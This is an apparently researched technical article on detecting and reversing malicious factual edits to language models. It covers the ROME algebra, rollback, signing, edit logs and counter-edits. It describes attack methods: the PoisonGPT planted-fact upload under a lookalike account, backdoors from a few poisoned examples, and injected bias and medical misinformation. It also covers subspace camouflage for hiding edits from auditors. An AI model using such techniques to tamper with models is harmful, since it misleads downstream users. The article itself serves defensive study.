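# Reversing malicious edits to language models and restoring what the model knew

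## How a fact is edited, and what undoing the edit could mean

Knowledge editing, also known as model editing, is a set of techniques for changing a language model's answer to one factual question while leaving its other answers as they were. Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set during a long and costly training run. An editing method alters a small share of the weights, often within seconds, without repeating the training. Researchers developed these methods to correct mistakes and update stale facts, but an attacker can use them just as easily to plant a falsehood. Reversal is the attempt to restore the model's earlier behavior once someone finds or suspects an edit.

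Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, the prompt "The headquarter of Hellenic Army is in". The unedited model continued with "Athens, Greece." They then edited it to answer Glasgow. The subject is the Greek army, the relation is the location of its headquarters, the original object (o) is Athens and the edited object (o′) is Glasgow. The edit is written as (s, r, o → o′).

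### From prompt to answer

GPT2-XL is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through 48 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The layer adds the outputs of both to each token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

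The feed-forward block has two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the function turn the token's vector into a longer vector, k. The second matrix, W, multiplies k to produce the vector that the block adds, v = Wk. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this is almost identical to a key–value memory, a store that returns the value filed under a given key.

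Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the idea to W as a whole. They treated W as the matrix that brings WK as close to V as possible, where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the matching values. Multiplying W by the key for the Hellenic Army then yields, approximately, a vector that steers the later layers towards "Athens". Many facts share the same entries of W, and no single entry holds this one. W produces the value for a fact only when it is multiplied by the right key.

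Meng and colleagues chose this location based on an experiment they called causal tracing. They ran GPT2-XL on 1,000 facts it knew, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Next, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector at a time. Restoring a vector at the subject's last token, around layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. When they tested the two parts of the layer separately at that token, the feed-forward blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, which is "Army" in the running example.

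### The ROME update

The same paper introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes W in a single middle layer, layer 18 in GPT2-XL. The method needs two vectors. To get the key k, it runs the model on several short random texts that end in "Hellenic Army", reads off the key at the last token each time, and averages. To get the new value v\*, it searches by repeated small adjustments for a vector that makes the model answer "Glasgow" when it replaces the block's normal output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Hellenic Army is a" close to what it was, so that the army does not turn into a football club along the way. ROME then adds this matrix to W:

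Δ = (v\* − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Δ is the update matrix, the edited weights minus the original weights. Wk is the value that the unedited matrix returns for the subject, so v\* − Wk is the step from the old value to the new one. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C = KKᵀ is a square matrix that describes how the entries of typical keys vary together, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Nobody has the full list of keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia text. The denominator is a single number.

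The formula gives the new matrix Ŵ that minimizes the error ‖ŴK − V‖ while satisfying Ŵk = v\* exactly. If W was already the best fit to the old pairs, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Imposing the constraint through a Lagrange multiplier Λ, here a column vector, changes this condition to ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives ΔC = Λkᵀ, so Δ = ΛkᵀC⁻¹. Substituting this into (W + Δ)k = v\* gives Λ = (v\* − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

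Δ is therefore a rank-one matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row vector, kᵀC⁻¹. Some repair methods exploit this structure. The formula also shows why the edit has side effects. For any other key k′, the edit adds (v\* − Wk) multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (kᵀC⁻¹k) to the output, so if a subject's key overlaps with that of the Hellenic Army, its output also shifts partly toward Glasgow.

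In a toy example with two-entry vectors, let W and C both be the identity matrix, [1 0; 0 1], with a semicolon between rows. Let k = (1, 0), and let the value (1, 0) stand for Athens and (0, 1) for Glasgow. The formula gives Δ = [−1 0; 1 0], and the edited matrix [0 0; 1 1] returns Glasgow for the key (1, 0). The key (0, 1), which stands for a subject already in Glasgow, still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0, 1.4). The edit has shifted this output by six tenths of the difference between the Athens and Glasgow values, in the direction of Glasgow.

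On GPT2-XL, the whole procedure takes about two seconds on one GPU. It changes the fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the link from the Space Needle to Seattle and the link from Seattle to the Space Needle need separate edits.

### Other editing methods, and what attackers can do with them

ROME is a locate-then-edit method, which means it picks the layer thought to hold a fact and computes a change to that layer's weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which scales this approach up to thousands of facts at once. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J. It also doesn't require each new key to return exactly its new value. Instead, it fits the new key-value pairs by least squares, which gives a direct formula for a whole batch of edits (*A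 Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024).

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection that removes from the update every component that would act on a sample of keys worth preserving, so the edited matrix returns the old values for those keys. In practice, the sample comes from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the published results up to 3,000 successive edits but saw performance degrade after about 5,000.

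*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which edits a fact without first locating where the model stores it. MEND trains small helper networks in advance on many sample edits. Ordinary training on a corrected answer would produce a gradient, the direction in which each weight should move to make that answer more likely. The helper networks convert this gradient into a weight change that leaves unrelated answers mostly unchanged.

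In-context editing adds text to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) places demonstrations before the question. Some state the new fact, some help the model apply it more widely, and others show unrelated facts that should not change. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines an edit as successful if the added text changes the output from the old answer, o, to the new one, o′. The edit lasts only as long as that text stays in the prompt.

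In *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of editing, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected the attacks that researchers had already demonstrated. Li and colleagues used as few as 15 poisoned examples and two minutes of computing to plant backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give the output an attacker wants. Chen and colleagues inserted one gender-biased sentence into Meta's Llama 3 and found more bias in most of the other categories they tested. They also planted medical misinformation such as "Boiled garlic water cures COVID-19". Hazra and colleagues used ROME to write an unethical response into a model, which then gave more unethical responses on other topics too. In experiments by Ju and colleagues, false facts spread from edited models to unedited ones as the models conversed. Several of these effects extend well beyond the edited sentence, so a repair that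 corrects only that sentence may leave much of the harm in place.

### Weights, answers and behavior

Undoing the Glasgow edit can mean restoring the original weights, so that every entry of W has its old value. It can also mean restoring the original behavior, so that the repaired model computes the same probabilities as the unedited one on every prompt. In the weakest sense, it means restoring the original answer, so that the model again places the headquarters in Athens. Restoring the weights also restores the behavior and the answer. The behavior can be restored without the old weights, because different weights can compute the same function. A model that gives the original answer again may still have different weights and behave differently on other prompts.

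The toy matrix shows how a repair can restore the correct answer without restoring the model's original behavior. Suppose a repairer knows which fact changed and runs ROME again to write Athens back (a counter-edit). The repairer estimates C from different text than the attacker did, so the row vector kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k) is (1, 0.5) instead of the attacker's (1, 0). The counter-edit adds [1 0.5; −1 −0.5] to the edited matrix and produces [1 0.5; 0 0.5]. The key (1, 0) now returns (1, 0), which is Athens. But the counter-edit also damages a fact that the malicious edit had left alone, because the key (0, 1) now returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two cities.

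Youssef and colleagues report a milder case in their reversal experiments. They edited GPT-J to say that Graham Barrow plays as a linebacker. The unedited model had continued the prompt with "a midfielder, but they", and the repaired model continued it with "a midfielder, but he". The repair restored the position, but the probabilities of later words in the sentence had shifted.

The original object is whatever the model answered before the edit, whether or not it was true. For example, before any edit, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B described Charles Nungesser, a French aviator, as native to the United States, and a perfect reversal would restore that error. In-context edits are a special case because they never change the weights, so reversing them concerns only the answer and the behavior.

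### What the repairer may hold

A repairer is in the best position with reference weights, a trusted copy of the model from before the suspected edit. Subtracting these from the current weights gives the update matrix Δ, whichever editing method was used, provided nothing else has changed. This matrix can also reveal what the edit was about. For a ROME edit, ΔC = Λkᵀ, so multiplying Δ by C gives the direction of the subject's key. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this property to attack edits that erase private data. Given a pool of candidates that included the right ones, they recovered over 99 percent of the edited subjects in a version of Llama 3. A repairer with both sets of weights could run the same analysis.

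Other repairers have a log of edits. If the log contains the update matrices, they can subtract the unwanted one from the weights. If it contains only requests of the form (s, r, o → o′), they know that o should be restored but still have to compute a new change to the weights. Logs are useful to organizations that edit their own models and later want to reverse an edit, but an attacker who distributes a tampered model is unlikely to include one.

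A repairer who has only a list of suspected facts can ask the model about each one to get its current answer. However, an answer of "Glasgow" does not show whether it came from an edit or from ordinary training, and the repairer needs an outside source for the replacement. An encyclopedia gives the correct answer, which may differ from the one the model gave before the edit.

The repairer may also have only the altered model. Youssef and colleagues define this case as one where the repairer has the edited matrix and all the untouched weights, but neither the original matrix nor any part of (s, r, o → o′). Removing an edit under these conditions is blind reversal. The case is realistic because, as they stress in their position paper, public platforms let users download a model, change it and upload it again without anyone verifying the change. If the original model is still public, a repairer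 can often download it and avoid blind reversal. That is harder when the uploader has combined the edit with genuine further training, since there may be no clean copy of the improved model.

### CounterFact and the measures of success

Much of the evidence on editing and reversal comes from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for ROME. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false object for the same relation and supplies a prompt for the edit. Each record also has two paraphrase prompts, which test whether the edit holds when the wording changes, and ten neighborhood prompts, which concern other subjects that share the original object. If the fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the neighborhood prompts might concern the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbors because they lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal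 space, where an edit is most likely to affect other facts. These neighbors correspond to the key (0.6, 0.8) in the toy case.

| Measure | Prompts | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy score | The prompt used for the edit | Share of edits after which o′ is more probable than o |
| Paraphrase score | Rewordings of that prompt | The same comparison |
| Neighborhood score | Prompts about related subjects | Share on which o is still more probable than o′ |
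| Reversal accuracy | Edited prompts, after a repair | Share on which the repaired model gives the original model's output |
| Editing accuracy | Edited prompts, after a repair | Share on which the repaired model still gives the edited output |
| KL divergence | Any prompts | Distance between two models' next-word probabilities, zero when they are identical |

Many papers call the measures in the first three rows efficacy or reliability, generalization or generality, and specificity or locality. On 7,500 CounterFact records, ROME raised GPT2-XL's efficacy score from 22.2 to 100.0 percent and reached a paraphrase score of 96.4, while the neighborhood score fell from 78.1 to 75.4. Plain fine-tuning, or further training on the new statement, also achieved full efficacy but lowered the neighborhood score to 40.4. The starting efficacy score of 22.2 means that the unedited model already rated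 the false object above the true one in more than a fifth of the records. Reversal accuracy avoids this problem by using the original model's own output as the standard.

The standard is still coarse, because Youssef and colleagues compare only the next token. In the Graham Barrow example, that token is "a", so a repaired model that went on to say "a goalkeeper" would also count as a success. Reversal accuracy and editing accuracy need not add up to 100 percent, because a repaired model can give an answer that is neither the original nor the edited one.

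KL divergence measures differences in probability even when the top answer is unchanged. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens x, of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), where p is the original model's probability and q is the edited or repaired model's. Suppose there are only two possible continuations, and the original model gives Athens 0.8 and Glasgow 0.2. An edited model that gives Athens 0.01 and Glasgow 0.99 has a divergence of about 3.2, using natural logarithms. A repaired model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 answers Athens again, but its divergence is about 0.09.

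The meaning of a KL divergence score depends on the prompts used to compute it. Mitchell and colleagues use randomly chosen unrelated inputs to check for side effects. Youssef and colleagues use prompts about the edited facts, which shows how fully the model's response to those prompts has recovered but doesn't test the rest of its behavior. Both calculations, like reversal accuracy, require the original model. Researchers who make the edit themselves have that model, but someone attempting a blind reversal does not and so cannot use these measures.

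## Restoring saved weights or subtracting a recorded edit

In 2023, the company Mithril Security uploaded an edited language model to Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they downloaded GPT-J from the page of its developer, the research group EleutherAI, and used ROME to change one fact, making "Yuri Gagarin" the "first man who landed on the moon". They uploaded the result under the account name EleuterAI, which drops the "h" from the real name.

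Huynh and Hardouin then ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 percent. They concluded that standard evaluations can hardly detect such an edit. ToxiGen doesn't test factual knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about evaluations in general. But a benchmark will reveal an edit only if it includes a question about the edited fact.

According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), users downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the page for violating its terms of service. The page had a disclaimer that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but nothing on the page mentioned the false fact. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and wanted to study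 it. Mithril also used the stunt to advertise a product that certifies where a model came from.

Disabling the page did not affect copies already downloaded, but anyone who had one could replace it with GPT-J from EleutherAI. The two models were essentially the same apart from the edited fact about the moon landing, so replacing one with the other lost nothing of value. The attackers' own code also made the edit reversible, because the ROME function they called returns the original values of the weights it changed along with the edited model.

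### Checking that a reference is genuine

This repair depends on a copy that the repairer has reason to trust. One basic check uses a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a command that hashes downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes on the hub. The command detects changes made after the download, but it would not have detected PoisonGPT, because the hub's hashes for the fake page matched the edited files.

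A digital signature also identifies who vouches for the files. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes this way and marks signed changes "Verified". Signing is optional, but Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* warns that an uploader can enter anyone's name as the author of an unsigned change.

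*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing whole models. The developer lists the hash of every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the list, so an attacker who swaps a single file invalidates the signature. Google (2025) recommends combining this with Sigstore, a service that links signatures to existing login identities and records them in a public log, where anyone can look for signatures on malicious files.

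Some developers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

A valid signature is only useful to someone who knows whose signature to expect. The checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the expected identity as an input, so a model signed by an impostor would pass if the user mistakenly entered the impostor's identity. A failed check doesn't prove malicious tampering, because harmless fine-tuning or conversion to another file format also changes the hashes.

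The more serious gap is that a signature doesn't reveal edits made before signing. Google states that its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, so a model edited during training or packaging would still receive a valid signature. If a repairer used that model as the reference, the subtraction would show no edit and a rollback would restore the false fact.

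Repeating the training would not settle how a model was produced either. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, even with the original data and code. Mithril's proposed product would instead issue a cryptographic proof that particular data and code produced a particular model.

### What a full rollback discards

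If the saved copy is genuine, restoring it in full removes every edit made since, whichever method the attacker used. But if the current weights are W₀ + Δ_bad + Δ_good, where Δ_bad is the malicious edit and Δ_good is all the useful changes, restoring W₀ discards both. PoisonGPT had no useful changes to lose, but a company that has spent months adapting a model to its own work may lose a great deal.

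The company can start from the clean copy and repeat the legitimate changes. ROME edits take seconds to repeat, but repeating fine-tuning requires the same training data and computing time. Alternatively, the company can restore only the matrices that the bad edit changed. ROME changes a single matrix, so restoring it keeps any later training in the rest of the model. However, the false fact was present during that training, and the other weights may have adapted to it.

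Keeping recent backups limits the loss, but each full copy of GPT-J takes about 12 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Recording each edit takes far less space. In GPT2-XL, the matrix that ROME changes has about 10 million entries, but the rank-one update can be stored as two vectors totaling 8,000 numbers. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses the separate problem of keeping the good edits when a repairer has neither the original model nor a log of the edits.

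### OneEdit: keeping every update

*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that stores its updates so it can remove them later. Users request edits in ordinary language, and a small language model turns each request into a triple, such as (USA, President, Biden). The system then looks up the subject and relation in a knowledge graph, a database of such triples.

If the graph already holds the same triple, the system does nothing. If it holds no object for that subject and relation, the system adds the triple, edits the model and saves the update. If it holds a different object, the system retrieves the saved update for the old object, subtracts it from the weights and then edits in the new object. For methods such as ROME, the system saves both the old weights of the edited layer and the difference between the old and new weights. If an election returns a former president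 to office, the system can add the stored update back instead of computing a new one.

Zhang and colleagues introduced this step because repeated edits to one fact leave traces of earlier answers in the weights. They tested it by having two or three simulated users change the same fact in turn. In the results below, reliability is the share of edited prompts that get the latest answer, and locality is the share of unrelated prompts whose output stays the same.

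| Model and method | Reliability, 2 users | Locality, 2 users | Reliability, 3 users | Locality, 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT alone | 99.8% | 42.1% | 98.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-J, OneEdit with MEMIT | 83.3% | 98.9% | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2-7B, MEMIT alone | 97.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2-7B, OneEdit with MEMIT | 85.1% | 99.3% | 85.2% | 99.4% |

OneEdit prevented most of the damage to unrelated answers on GPT-J, but on Qwen2-7B there was almost no damage to prevent. On both models, the new edit succeeded less often with OneEdit than with MEMIT alone. Zhang and colleagues say that performance drops when the small language model extracts the wrong triple or the graph lacks relevant facts. They report that on GPT-J, OneEdit took 10 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for two successive MEMIT edits and 26 for three. The OneEdit figure covers the time for one edit because they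 treat the time for subtraction as negligible.

None of these measures compares the model after a rollback with the model before the edit. Zhang and colleagues also propose using the stored updates to remove malicious edits, but they don't test this. The graph can detect that two requests conflict but not which is true, and the procedure always favors the newer one. A vandal's false statement will therefore replace an earlier correct one until somebody notices. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system's security is still rudimentary.

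### Why subtraction can damage a later edit

Zhang and colleagues write that their procedure perfectly eliminates the earlier edit, which is true if nothing else has changed since. In their tests, it also helps that the system subtracts the old update before computing the new one. A problem arises when an organization makes a legitimate edit before discovering a malicious one already in place.

Call the original matrix W₀ and the malicious update Δ₁. The organization later edits a different subject, with key k₂, and wants the matrix to return the value v₂\*. ROME computes its update, Δ₂, from the weights as they are at that moment, so

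(W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂)k₂ = v₂\*

When the organization discovers the malicious edit and subtracts Δ₁, the legitimate edit no longer reaches its target:

(W₀ + Δ₂)k₂ = v₂\* − Δ₁k₂

The error is Δ₁k₂, the malicious edit's side effect on the other subject. The legitimate edit had compensated for that side effect, and the compensation remains after the malicious edit is removed.

In the earlier toy example, W₀ is [1 0; 0 1]. The value (1, 0) stands for Athens and (0, 1) for Glasgow. The malicious edit to the Hellenic Army is Δ₁ = [−1 0; 1 0]. Suppose that another organization, with the key (0.8, 0.6), really has moved from Athens to Glasgow. Before any edit, its key returned (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to Athens than to Glasgow. The malicious edit shifted this to (0, 1.4), so the legitimate edit needs only a small correction to reach (0, 1). With C equal to the identity matrix, the ROME formula gives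 Δ₂ = [0 0; −0.32 −0.24].

Subtracting Δ₁ leaves [1 0; −0.32 0.76]. The key (0.8, 0.6) now returns (0.8, 0.2), which is much closer to Athens. The repair removed the false fact about the army but also unintentionally undid a true update.

For two ROME edits in the same layer, the repairer can correct the error exactly by adding Δ₁k₂a₂ᵀ, where a₂ᵀ = k₂ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂). In the example, this produces [0.36 −0.48; 0.32 1.24], the same matrix that the legitimate edit would have produced on clean weights. The log must contain k₂ and a₂ as well as the updates. With many later edits, it is simpler to restore the weights from just before the malicious edit and redo the later legitimate edits in order.

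Like any side effect of a ROME edit, the error grows with the overlap between the two subjects' keys, and it may change the model's answer. The calculation is more complicated for methods such as MEMIT, which edit several layers, because removing an update from an early layer changes the keys that later layers receive.

Some methods also deliberately make later updates depend on earlier edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) describes a version of MEMIT that uses the keys of previous edits to avoid disturbing those edits when it computes a new one. This protection helps the first subject return to its original value after the first edit is subtracted, but the later edit is still off by Δ₁k₂.

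*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) measured the effect of this dependence when researchers erase several concepts from a model. Erasing them one after another produced different weights from adding together separately computed edits, and the difference was 61 to 71 percent of the total size of the edit. The results also depended on the order. After the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre were erased, the model's loss on the Colosseum, which neither edit targeted, was 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other. Higher loss means the model gives the expected words less probability.

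### Edits that never enter the original weights

An editing method can avoid the subtraction problem by storing edits separately from the original weights, so that undoing an edit means removing a component. *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) distinguishes such designs from attempts to recover a model after direct changes to its weights.

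*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches a table of edits to one layer of the model. Each entry contains a key, a replacement value and a radius. When the vector entering the layer lies within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE replaces the layer's normal output with the stored value. Otherwise, the layer works as before. Deleting an entry restores the output of the original weights for the inputs that entry matched.

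In GRACE, however, one entry can cover several edits. When a new edit falls near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius instead of adding an entry. After 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model, the table had 137 keys, or about seven edits per key, so deleting one key could remove several edits. When a nearby edit has a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and shrinks the existing key's radius. Deleting the new entry doesn't restore the old radius unless the editor has recorded it.

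*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) introduced SoLA, which freezes each edit once it is complete so later edits don't change it. Each edit gets its own LoRA module, a pair of small matrices A and B whose product adds BAx to a layer's normal output W₀x. SoLA also stores the internal vector of the edit input's last token as a key, and activates the module only when a new input's vector is very close to that key. To undo an edit, the operator deletes its key.

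Luo and colleagues demonstrate this on five questions from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Before editing, the model placed the star Nu Cancri in Hydra. The edit corrected this to Cancer, and deleting the key brought back Hydra. Three other deletions restored the model's original wrong answers, and the fifth edit, whose key they kept, still worked. The test is small, but the result follows from the design because the original weights never changed. Luo and colleagues call this the first reversible editing method, although OneEdit had already used stored updates for rollback in 2024.

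These designs require the editor to make every change through the added component and keep the keys with the model. Anyone who runs the model also needs software that performs the lookup. The edits can also be narrow. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-J edited with GRACE answered every edited prompt correctly but scored zero on related questions, such as those that reversed the relation or required one more step of reasoning.

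An attacker has no reason to accept any of this, because ROME produces an ordinary weight file that runs in standard software and has no separate component for a defender to find and delete.

### What the difference between two models reveals

A repairer with reference weights may also want to know which facts an attacker changed. This is useful when the same update also contains legitimate edits, or when an organization needs to know which false answers its users may have received. KSTER, the attack that Sun and colleagues built to recover erased data, can help identify those facts. The researchers suggest that auditors could also use it to check whether an update contains only the corrections its publisher claims.

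KSTER first looks for the edited subjects. When MEMIT makes a batch of N edits, the update matrix in the earliest edited layer normally has rank N, so the repairer can tell the number of edits from the rank. The repairer multiplies this matrix by C, as for a single ROME edit, and then applies a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. This gives N directions that span the same space as the edited subjects' keys.

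The repairer next runs the reference model on a generic sentence containing each candidate subject and records the subject's key. A generic sentence is enough because the words around the subject affect its key very little. The score is the fraction of the key's length that lies in the recovered space. In the toy example, the malicious edit has the single direction (1, 0), so the Hellenic Army's key scores 1 and the key (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6.

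In the other stage, KSTER looks for the question that the attacker edited. Editing usually concentrates a model's next-word probabilities on the new answer, which lowers their entropy (a measure of uncertainty). For each recovered subject, KSTER tries a list of candidate prompts on both the edited model and the reference model. It scores each prompt by the drop in entropy from the reference model to the edited one, divided by the edited model's entropy. A drop from 3 to 0.1 scores 29, while a drop from 3 to 2 scores 0.5. Running the highest-scoring prompt on the reference model then gives the original object.

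For 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 with CounterFact facts, comparing only the two models' outputs recovered 68 percent of the subjects, compared with 99 percent for KSTER. The correct prompt ranked first for 51 percent of the subjects and in the top 20 for 94 percent. Over the whole procedure, the original output ranked first in 32 percent of cases and in the top 20 in 74 percent. On zsRE, these two figures were 7 and 42 percent.

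Some of the errors would matter little to a repairer. For the band Anaal Nathrakh, the true prompt was "was created in", but KSTER ranked prompts such as "was developed in" above it, which would still direct a repairer to the band's place of origin. A bigger limitation is that Sun and colleagues assume the investigator knows the editing method and its settings and has candidate lists that include the right answers. An exact copy of C is less important, since an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well as one from the standard 100,000. Fine-tuning between the two copies would also interfere, because it changes the matrix in many directions unrelated to the edits.

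To protect erased data, Sun and colleagues propose subspace camouflage, which an attacker could use as well. It mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the update. For a single edit, the editor replaces k with k̃ = k + αk_d, where k_d is the decoy's key, scaled to the same length as k, and α sets the strength of the disguise. The update becomes

Δ′ = (v\* − Wk) k̃ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̃ᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying Δ′ by k still gives v\* − Wk, so the edit works as before on its real subject. In the toy example, a decoy with the key (0, 1) and α = 1 gives Δ′ = [−1 −1; 1 1]. The Hellenic Army and the decoy now both score about 0.71, so an investigator can't tell which one the edit was about. The edited matrix, [0 −1; 1 2], still returns Glasgow for the army, but it changes the decoy's output from (0, 1) to (−1, 2).

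With 100 edits to Llama 3 and no camouflage, the true subjects had an average rank of about 51, where 50.5 would be perfect. At α = 5, the average rank for MEMIT was 394, and 96 percent of the edits still succeeded. Stronger camouflage did more damage, and at α = 7 only 46 percent of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded. The model also produced more false statements about the decoy subjects once α reached 3.

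A repairer who has the reference weights can remove a camouflaged edit exactly. The edited weights minus the reference weights equal Δ′, whatever directions it contains, so subtracting Δ′ from the edited weights restores the reference. In the toy example, [0 −1; 1 2] − [−1 −1; 1 1] = [1 0; 0 1]. Camouflage is a problem only for a repairer who wants to keep some of the edits in Δ′, because it hides which subjects those edits concern.

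## Editing the fact back

Someone who has neither the original weights nor a stored copy of the unwanted update can still attempt a counter-edit if they know which fact was changed and what the model used to answer. A counter-edit adds a new update on top of the unwanted one, whereas OneEdit subtracts the unwanted one.

Caddeo and colleagues tested counter-edits on GPT2-XL and GPT-J with about 1,000 CounterFact records. For a record such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", they edited the answer from French to English and scored the model. They then swapped the two objects in the request to change the answer back, ran the same method again and scored the result. They reset the model before the next test. They used ROME, MEMIT (in batches of facts) and, on GPT-J only, FT-L, which fine-tunes the feed-forward block of a single layer on the new statement. These conditions favor the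 repairer, because the counter-edit uses the same method, layer and prompt as the attack.

They also measured perplexity on 1,000 English sentences from sources such as Wikipedia, books and news. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and a lower value means the model predicts the text better. In the table, a perplexity ratio of 1 means no change from the unedited model. Each cell gives the result after the edit, followed by the result after the counter-edit.

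| Method and model | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighborhood (%) | Median perplexity ratio | Largest perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 100 → 99.9 | 97.7 → 96.1 | 75.6 → 78.4 | 1.0001 → 1.0001 | 80,459 → 3,834 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 100 → 99.9 | 99.8 → 97.9 | 79.0 → 83.9 | 1.0001 → 1.0004 | 1,204 → 1,229,461 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 94.5 → 98.9 | 80.9 → 96.2 | 77.0 → 78.4 | 1.0001 → 1.0002 | 1.0008 → 1.0014 |
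| MEMIT, GPT-J | 100 → 99.7 | 95.5 → 98.3 | 81.3 → 83.5 | 1.0003 → 1.0003 | 1.002 → 1.005 |
| FT-L, GPT-J | 100 → 100 | 97.0 → 99.5 | 10.2 → 99.3 | 1.02 → 1.08 | 1.68 → 2.53 |

After the edit, the efficacy and paraphrase scores count the prompts on which the model gives the false object a higher probability than the original. After the counter-edit, they count the prompts on which the original is more probable. The neighborhood score always counts prompts on which the original is more probable.

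The counter-edit made the original object more probable than the false one on at least 98.9 percent of the edited prompts, and on most paraphrases of them. Median perplexity hardly changed with ROME and MEMIT. With FT-L, the edit raised it to 2 percent above the original, and the counter-edit raised it further, to 8 percent above. ROME also severely damaged the model in 0.4 percent of cases, and the counter-edit didn't fix any of them.

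Caddeo and colleagues conclude that a counter-edit reliably restores the target fact but doesn't completely undo the edit. The algebra of ROME shows what remains of the edit.

### What the counter-edit cancels

Let W₀ be the original matrix and k the subject's key. Let v₁ be the value the attacker wrote in and v₂ the value the repairer writes in. The row vector from the ROME formula is

uᵀ = kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

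and multiplying it by k gives 1. The malicious edit produces

W₁ = W₀ + (v₁ − W₀k)uᵀ

so W₁k = v₁. The counter-edit starts from W₁. The key hasn't changed, because the model computes it before it reaches the edited matrix. The result is

W₂ = W₁ + (v₂ − v₁)uᵀ = W₀ + (v₂ − W₀k)uᵀ

The attacker's value v₁ has dropped out. What remains is the original model edited to assert a fact it already held.

W₂ equals W₀ only if v₂ = W₀k, and the repairer doesn't know W₀k. ROME instead searches for a value that makes the original object highly probable, within limits on how far the value may move. If the unedited model gave Athens a probability of 60 percent, nothing in this search makes it stop at 60. The attacker can also have a small indirect influence on v₂, because ROME penalizes changes to the model's general output about the subject, and it measures those changes against the current model, which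 is the edited one.

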